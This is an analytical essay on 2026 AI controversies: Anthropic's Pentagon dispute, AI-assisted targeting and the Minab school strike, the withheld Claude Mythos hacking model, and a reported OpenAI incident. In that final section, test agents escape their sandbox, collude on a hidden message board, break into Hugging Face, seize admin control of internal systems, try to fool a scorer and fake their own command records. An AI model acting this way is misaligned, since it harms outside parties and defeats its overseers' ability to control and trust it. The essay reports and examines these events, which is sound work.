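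Nobody accused Claude of misbehaving in this dispute, so the two communities had no unusual model behaviour to interpret. Catastrophic-risk writers mostly discussed the government's attempt to ruin Anthropic for refusing its demands, while ethics-focused writers were more interested in what Anthropic had already agreed to.

### From classified networks to the courts

In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defence contracts, to offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Claude was the first leading model to run on classified networks, largely through Palantir's software, which includes the Maven Smart System. Military staff use Maven to combine intelligence, review possible targets and plan strikes.

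Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept.

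Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to force Anthropic to supply the model on his terms. Alternatively, he could declare the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied Claude was essential to national security and the second implied it was a danger to it.

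On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The next morning, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, with Claude still in use. Olson (2026) noted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* that the Pentagon would need months to remove Claude.

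OpenAI had reached its own agreement for classified work within hours of Hegseth's announcement, accepting that the Pentagon could use its model for "all lawful purposes". The contract barred the model from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and OpenAI planned to run the model only in the cloud so that nobody could install it in a drone. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence to the contract against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the rush had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal.

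Anthropic's prohibitions would have applied even to lawful uses, while OpenAI's original prohibitions mostly relied on existing law and Pentagon policy. Scott Alexander's post *"All Lawful Use": Much More Than You Wanted To Know* describes gaps in those rules. American agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. No statute bans fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean a human decision before each attack.

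Hegseth made his formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked most of the measures. She found that the Pentagon's records tied the designation to Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In August she ruled that the blacklisting was illegal.

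The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend a designation made under a 2018 procurement law, because a suspension would have forced the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war. In the latest ruling, on 25 September, it found for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

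Both rulings can stand because the courts answered different questions. Lin decided that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, while the appeals court decided that the Pentagon had enough reason to keep Claude out of its systems. By the time of the appeals ruling, the Pentagon had nearly finished removing Claude. On 5 October the BBC reported a September statement by the department that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven.

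### The case against coercing a lab

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has many readers in the catastrophic-risk community. In *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, posted before the deadline, he pointed out that the Pentagon had agreed to the restrictions when it signed the contract and was now trying to change the terms. If Anthropic declined, he wrote, the Pentagon could cancel and buy from somebody else. He objected to its threat to ruin the company instead with a label that the government had previously reserved for foreign firms. Mowshowitz took much the same view in a long series of posts, and both worried about the precedent as well as the company.

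The evidence for coercion is good. An official who simply thought Claude was unsafe would have had no reason to threaten to force Anthropic to supply it. Lin reached a similar conclusion from the Pentagon's records.

Some catastrophic-risk writers also fear that AI will help a small group take power and keep it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could do those people's jobs. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can leak a list of dissidents. Rob Wiblin interviewed Davidson about the idea at length on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Amodei made a similar argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worried that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's help. On this view, both red lines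 protect jobs in which a person can refuse to cooperate.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who belongs to neither community, argued that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei predicts, a government can hardly let a private company decide how the armed forces use it. This is awkward for the many catastrophic-risk writers who want governments to control AI companies, and for Soares, who wants governments to halt the whole race, because they cannot object to state control as such. They can reply that a law limiting every company is different from pressure on one company to remove its limits. That seems right, but their complaint is then about how the Pentagon used its power and for what purpose. A government with better motives might still need considerable control over Anthropic.

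The September ruling gives the catastrophic-risk community a new reason to worry. Much of alignment research is about what a model will refuse to do. If a court accepts that designing a model to refuse lawful orders might make its developer a security risk, every developer that wants military contracts has a reason to train its models to obey. The effect may be limited, because the ruling covers only what the Pentagon buys.

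Mowshowitz backed Anthropic against the Pentagon but criticised it for loosening its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Anthropic published the new version on the day Amodei met Hegseth. The company had previously committed not to train a more dangerous model without adequate safeguards. It now promised mainly to publish plans and risk reports, and to consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the danger serious. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned commitments people had relied on. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Time that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the change.

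Anthropic weakened a promise about extinction in the same week that it held firm against two military uses. No public evidence shows that pressure from the Pentagon caused the change, but the timing shows why some people were uneasy about treating Anthropic as the community's champion. Soares's demand that developers stop making models smarter applies to Anthropic too, regardless of what it refuses to sell to the Pentagon.

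### What the red lines leave out

Ethics-focused critics had noticed Anthropic's military work before the dispute. When the company announced its partnership with Palantir in 2024, Gebru remarked sarcastically on how much it cared about "existential risks to humanity".

That autumn Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker published a paper about commercial AI models in military systems. They argued that public discussion had concentrated on whether AI could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, and had neglected its present use for surveillance and finding targets. They also warned that models trained on personal data could expose that data to military use. They proposed keeping commercial models and personal data out of military systems. This is a more specific version of the distraction argument, and later events supported it. Within eighteen months, an army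 was planning strikes with software that included one of those models.

Amodei's statement of refusal confirms how narrow the red lines are. In it, he supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence and for planning operations, and he called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. He also left open the possibility of fully autonomous weapons, writing that current models were not reliable enough for them and offering to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. A model could therefore monitor everyone in a foreign city and recommend which building to bomb without crossing either line, as long as a person approved the attack.

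In July 2026, the monitoring group Airwars published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive report made with the AI Now Institute. It follows a fictional, simplified attack through six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, the strike, and an assessment afterwards. Its makers say that advanced militaries already use the technology it depicts, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

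An army is watching a disused community centre in a neighbouring country. A phone enters the area and sends a text, which software translates as including the words "launching soon". No human translator is available. The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and rates his likelihood of being a combatant at seven out of ten, based on his contacts, social media posts and movements on hacked security cameras. Seven is the threshold. The analyst has three minutes to check the evidence, runs out of time and confirms the score. Commanders then send a drone, whose software identifies men loading crates.

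Each program in the sequence can introduce an error, which the next program uses as correct input. Khlaaf described this in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a chain of algorithms, "each with their own pitfalls". Nothing up to that point would cross Anthropic's red lines, because Christo is not American and people approve every step.

This is a decision-support system, military software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. More than 200 civil-society groups, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, want governments and companies to stop using AI anywhere in the kill chain, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Such a ban would rule out much of what Anthropic was willing to sell.

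A second criticism is that no company should write these rules. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who is adjacent to this debate but belongs to neither community, argued in Lawfare that Congress should set the limits, not Anthropic or the Pentagon. OpenAI's deal is the best evidence for his view, because a company's rule protects people only while the customer needs that company, and the Pentagon had found another supplier by the end of the day. Pentagon officials also complained about a private firm setting policy, but they wanted fewer restrictions and the civil-society groups wanted more.

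Anthropic's limits were narrow, but it gave up a large contract to keep them, which suggests they were sincere. Critics who doubted the company's warnings about a new model that April had less reason to doubt it in this dispute, because it was telling an important customer that its own product was not good enough.

### When a person approves what the software suggests

Khlaaf turns Amodei's point about reliability against him. Her argument goes like this:

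1. Claude is too unreliable to choose and attack targets on its own, as Anthropic accepts.
2. In decision support, a person has to approve each recommendation, but people tend to approve recommendations without checking them.
3. If nobody checks the recommendations, about as many of the model's mistakes lead to attacks as if no person were involved.
4. Therefore Claude is also too unreliable for decision support.

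Nearly everything depends on the second step. In remarks published by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf says that people are "prone to just accepting" what an algorithm recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias and have studied it for decades.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about four in ten of the problems it failed to report, while students without it missed almost none of them. When the aid gave wrong instructions, students followed them about two-thirds of the time, even though other instruments showed the instructions were wrong.

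Experience makes people less likely to trust automated advice too much, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. A 2012 review of research on medical software by Kate Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice made a wrong decision about 26% more likely. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much, and those who knew more were more careful. Soldiers made a similar mistake in Iraq in 2003, when Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had wrongly classified as threats.

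None of these experiments tested officers using Claude to choose targets. But military officials have the same concern, which they describe with the phrase "The computer said to do this", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The Decoder.

The evidence shows that people defer to automated recommendations too often, but not always, which is weaker than the second step of Khlaaf's argument requires. Suppose that 5 of every 100 recommendations are wrong. An autonomous weapon would act on all 5. A reviewer as deferential as Skitka's students would let through about 3, and a careful reviewer who caught four in five mistakes would let through 1. Whether a model is reliable enough for decision support therefore depends on who is checking it and how much time they have.

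Military personnel had very little time for each targeting decision in the Iran war. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Vision of Humanity describes an exercise in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It also describes a later goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, which would give each person 72 seconds per decision if a team of 20 shared them equally.

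Speed also increases the number of decisions, so an army can attack more wrong targets even if it reviews each recommendation more carefully. With the same invented error rate, an army that considered 50 recommendations a day without checking any would attack 2 or 3 wrong targets a day. If it considered 1,000 a day and its staff caught four out of five mistakes, it would attack 10. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

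The best reply to Khlaaf is that she should compare decision support with the same staff working without it, not with perfection. Analysts also trust informants, out-of-date files and each other. If excessive trust made a tool unusable, armies would have to give up most of their intelligence sources. On this view, the remedy is more time and better checks, and a model that helps people find mistakes could save lives.

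The reply is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those figures cover image recognition before Claude was added, so they don't show how the present system performs. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Harm increased, though that alone doesn't prove the software caused it. Khlaaf, a safety engineer, would add that the people deploying a system have to show it is safe enough, rather than critics having to prove it isn't.

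A different reply is that reliability was never the only reason for banning autonomous weapons. Even a person who usually approves what the software suggests might refuse to bomb a crowd of protesters, and a drone without an operator can't refuse. Khlaaf's argument doesn't address this point, but it does make the operator's ability to refuse look like a weaker protection, because an operator with 72 seconds may not realise there is anything to refuse.

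### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were there, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. Iran says at least 168 people died. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

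Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that the Trump administration first blamed Iran without offering evidence. More than 120 days later, the administration still had not directly accepted blame, though an official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by late October.

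Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters about the inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Drawing largely on Bloomberg's reporting, Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that satellite images had for years shown a playground, sports markings and walls between the school and the compound. According to The Decoder, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the correction never reached the main targeting database, which still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

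Maven then included the school among the sites it recommended for attack, Bloomberg's sources said. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg also found that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the lack of an assessment to staff cuts and to decisions that had reduced the team's role.

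What part Claude played is much less clear.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Maven included Claude when the war began | Several news reports, and the Pentagon's later statement that it had removed Claude from Maven |
| Central Command used Claude to help identify targets in Iran | The Wall Street Journal's report |
| Maven recommended the school site | People involved in the unpublished inquiry, speaking to Bloomberg |
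| Claude produced, ranked or checked that recommendation | None either way |
| Staff would have chosen the site without any AI | None either way, though the outdated record already existed |

Early reports that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day do not show that the school was one of them. Maven contains many programs, and an old database entry could have passed through it without any language model changing anything. The military itself may not know whether AI was involved. After Airwars and the Independent investigated a 2024 strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in Iraq, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, although a top official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting.

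Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved in Minab, but that if it had, the use would not have crossed the company's red lines. His statement is consistent with the contract. It is also the strongest evidence for the ethics-focused reading, because Hegseth could have accepted both red lines on 27 February and the military could still have attacked the school the next morning in the same way.

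The catastrophic-risk reading barely addresses that. Alexander and Mowshowitz were writing about whether the government could punish Anthropic, and the courts have shown that both writers had good reason to worry about this. But a reader who followed only their account could easily conclude that the important safeguards were the ones Anthropic was defending.

| Question | Alexander and Mowshowitz | Khlaaf and AI Now |
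|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The government tried to cripple a company that kept two limits on its model | Militaries rely on flawed AI to watch people and choose targets |
| What caused it? | Officials wanted powerful AI without a supplier's restrictions | Militaries want speed, and people trust the software's recommendations |
| What is the moral judgement? | The Pentagon may change supplier but should not ruin one for disagreeing | Nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to unreliable technology |
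| What is the remedy? | End the contract and buy elsewhere | Keep commercial models out of military targeting |

The Minab case supports Khlaaf's premise about deference, but the evidence comes only from anonymous accounts of an inquiry that nobody outside the government has read. It gives less support to the claim that an unreliable model caused the deaths. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that the speculation about AI was wrong. Bloomberg's later account complicates that headline but does not overturn it. In that account, people failed to update the record, software repeated the error in a list of recommendations, and other people trusted the list. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the humans may not have kept up.

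A system-safety engineer would investigate all of those causes. She would ask why a correction made in 2019 could not reach the database, who had cut the civilian-harm team, and why the schedule left so little time to look at a photograph. Khlaaf's training equips her well to ask these questions. This approach also suggests a narrower conclusion than a ban on decision support, because several of those failures could have killed the same children without any AI.

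Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compared each recommendation with recent satellite images might well have detected the playground. But the students Skitka tested often missed problems that their aid did not flag, and an officer who sees no warning about a building may likewise stop looking at it.

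## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos, April 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not want most people to use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working way to use it, such as a web page that takes over a visitor's computer, and people can know about a vulnerability without being able to exploit it.

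Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without finding the problem.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described their tests of the model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program and wrote a report, and another copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and important. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. In tests on known flaws in the Firefox browser,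 Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to write exploits, and the researchers thought the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their software first.

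On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The public therefore had a Mythos-class model two months after the announcement, without the cyber capabilities that had worried Anthropic.

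### The marketing argument

Heidy Khlaaf told the Guardian on 12 April that Mythos was "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business", according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute. She also told the Observer, in comments that appear in AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, that Anthropic had not compared Mythos with existing automated security tools. She said it had also given no false-positive rates, which would show how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. A high rate would make the tool much less useful, because somebody has to check every reported flaw.

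She also objected that Anthropic had not allowed even a limited release for independent evaluation. She said the company presented this as a public service, when it "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their ...". Later that month, she told the BBC that she saw "a lot of cracks" in the story that Mythos was too powerful to release, and in June she called the announcement "a marketing post".

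Emily Bender told the BBC that it was part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier, who belongs to neither community, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

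These critics claim both that Anthropic benefits from the announcement and that the announcement is exaggerated, and the two claims are easy to confuse. There is good reason to believe the first, since Anthropic got weeks of publicity for its most powerful product, a reputation for restraint and some very large customers. The restriction also had a cost, because companies normally lose sales when they delay a product. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended the company in October by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

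Even a large commercial benefit to Anthropic wouldn't show that the announcement was exaggerated. Suppose that before April a reader thought there was a 40% chance that Anthropic had a model this good at hacking. If the company would have made the same announcement whether or not it was true, the announcement isn't evidence either way, and the reader should stay at 40%. If the company was twice as likely to make it when it was true, the reader should move to about 57%. A commercial motive is a reason to stay closer to 40%, but the reader should go below 40% only if Anthropic was more likely to make the claim when it was false, which seems unlikely because customers can test the product.

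The AI industry has a record of exaggeration, which is better evidence than a motive. For example, Quanta Magazine pointed out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 described the TaskRabbit incident without mentioning how much the researchers had helped the model.

Khlaaf's complaints about missing evidence are also stronger than the point about motive. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were "difficult to verify", because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and describing them would help attackers. They published digital fingerprints of some of their reports so that people could later check that the reports had existed in April. This stops Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't show how many false alarms there were. Without knowing that, a careful reader in April had grounds to suspend judgement, though not to conclude that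 the claims were false.

### Support for the restriction, and doubts about who decided

Many catastrophic-risk writers thought Anthropic was right to hold the model back. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought it had crossed a threshold at which AI hacking became "quite scary", and that this made Glasswing necessary, though he did not consider the model a break in the trend given its greater size and the time that had passed. Others, such as Rob Wiblin, were less sure. He had presented an alarmed explainer for 80,000 Hours a few days after the announcement. When critics called him too alarmist, he answered that he was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

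Some people also saw a sign that humans could lose control of AI, which they considered worse than crime. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) urged policymakers to consider this risk as well as misuse. A model that can break into a network for a criminal might also escape from a test, as OpenAI's models did in July.

People could support the restriction without trusting Anthropic to make such decisions alone. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, said that software guardrails were not enough and AI chips needed built-in off-switches. A LessWrong user checked Anthropic's charts and found one whose caption and title seemed to contradict each other about whether Mythos hallucinated more than other models (*Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*). Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually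 take over the work. When it opened three levels of access to security professionals in October, they still had to apply to Anthropic.

That month Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, accused Anthropic of simply wanting to win the race to superintelligence. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (2026), a Chinese news report, the argument began with a draft federal law that Calvin and several other policy researchers believed Anthropic was promoting behind the scenes. They believed the law would override stricter state laws and make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous system. Calvin's attack led Amodei to list the decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including the delay to Mythos.

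| Question | Khlaaf | Mowshowitz |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | A company makes large claims that outsiders cannot check | Models can now hack well enough to be dangerous |
| What caused it? | Anthropic wants business and a reputation for safety | Developers can build much larger models |
| What is the moral judgement? | Secrecy should not pass for public service | Holding the model back was necessary |
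| What is the remedy? | Published error rates and independent evaluation | A head start for defenders |

The two remedies are compatible, because Anthropic could have given Mythos to both defenders and independent evaluators, and to some extent it did.

### What outside tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute received access and published its results soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

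The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. By May, a newer version had finished the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

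The research organisation Epoch AI published the most useful overall assessment, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, on 11 June 2026. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

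The review also explained why some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Some tests were run on an early version of Mythos Preview that really was close to GPT-5.5. Others were so easy for both models that they revealed no difference.

Most of these benchmarks measure exploits, and Anthropic ran some of the trials itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, built at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, that tests whether models can exploit 41 old flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained full control of that software using 21 of the flaws. In the standard setup, no other model did so with any of them. Anthropic's staff ran the Claude models, but the benchmark's developers verified the results from the complete transcripts. These results and the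 British tests make it hard to dismiss the jump in exploiting flaws as marketing.

Epoch AI was less certain about finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also brought much new money into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Khlaaf had asked for a comparison with existing tools. The best one comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data that other AI tools had already checked. Mythos produced five reports, one of which identified a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it did better than the earlier tools.

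Schneier still goes further than this evidence supports when he flatly denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI thought Mythos probably had the practical advantage of producing fewer false alarms, partly because a model that can write an exploit can check whether a flaw is real.

### The error rates arrive

Almost six weeks after Khlaaf complained about the missing rates, Anthropic published some in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Independent security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos rated high or critical. About 9% were not real. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

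| Date | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors working for Anthropic | Agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports |
| May | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | 90.6% of 1,752 flaws were real, and 62.4% were high or critical |
| September | Software maintainers | Rated 51.3% of flaws as high or critical, where Claude had rated 91.5% that way |

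The model was usually right when it reported a flaw, but much less reliable in judging how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's April estimate of thousands more high- and critical-severity flaws relied partly on the 89% agreement figure, which now looks too high.

Garrity also doubted how many of the reported flaws were real, because Anthropic's public ledger showed 245 withdrawn reports and only 202 fixed ones. These counts justify caution but do not prove him right, since more than 2,000 other reports were still waiting for a fix and Anthropic could have withdrawn some of the 245 for reasons other than being false. He also found that the company's totals were inconsistent, which supports Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

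Khlaaf was right about what was missing, and later figures show why it mattered. Her broader suggestion that the announcement was mainly marketing did not hold up for exploits. Her complaint about independent evaluation was partly right, since most outside experts had no access, although a government institute did.

### Was holding it back worth it?

The catastrophic-risk community was right that the ability was real, but it is harder to establish whether the restriction prevented serious harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was not far behind Mythos, and no cyber catastrophe followed. But Mythos was considerably better at writing exploits, and defenders were slow to fix the flaws it found. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed 75. If Anthropic had released the model without safeguards in April, attackers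 could have used it to look for the same flaws while nearly all of them were still unfixed.

The slow repairs also meant that the head start helped some defenders more than others. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable but generally available model, to check their own code had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers, who are often volunteers, already had too many reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. An ethics-focused critic could object that Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for finding flaws but $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, whose members have to fix many of them. But most public criticism was about whether the model was as good as Anthropic said.

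A series published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes another version of the marketing argument, that calling AI dangerous helps companies avoid regulation. The Mythos announcement seems to have had the opposite effect. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos", and argues that the model changed the terms of the American debate. President Trump, whose administration had mostly opposed restrictions, endorsed an AI "kill switch". Still, a company that draws regulators' attention may also get to help write the rules, and Calvin's complaint about the draft law was that Anthropic was doing this.

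## OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Three months after Anthropic withheld Mythos, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. One of the tests, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises. In each, a model is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in customers' versions, including the filters that block dangerous hacking. The tests took place in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept the models off the internet.

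Two models took part in the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and a research model that it never planned to release. OpenAI had trained the research model, which did most of the damage, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began two months before anyone outside the company knew about it.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
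|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on an internal service during training, and reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this late in the month |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service during a hacking test | Staff traced suspicious network activity to the test, missed the takeover and advised that the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI revoked credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing |
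| 8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, realised its models had attacked Hugging Face, and said so publicly |

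Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but the company did not yet know whose it was. The agents had run code on 41 of its servers, copied four private code repositories and seen some internal data. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models its users download. In its forensic analysis, the company counted about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

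### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at the company's offices, about 1,300 transcripts, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

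The investigators also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The usual account, which OpenAI gave in July, was that its models broke in to get the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise within hours of setting up the message board.

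Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained small fakes, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All this effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission and carried on.

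### A trained drive to succeed

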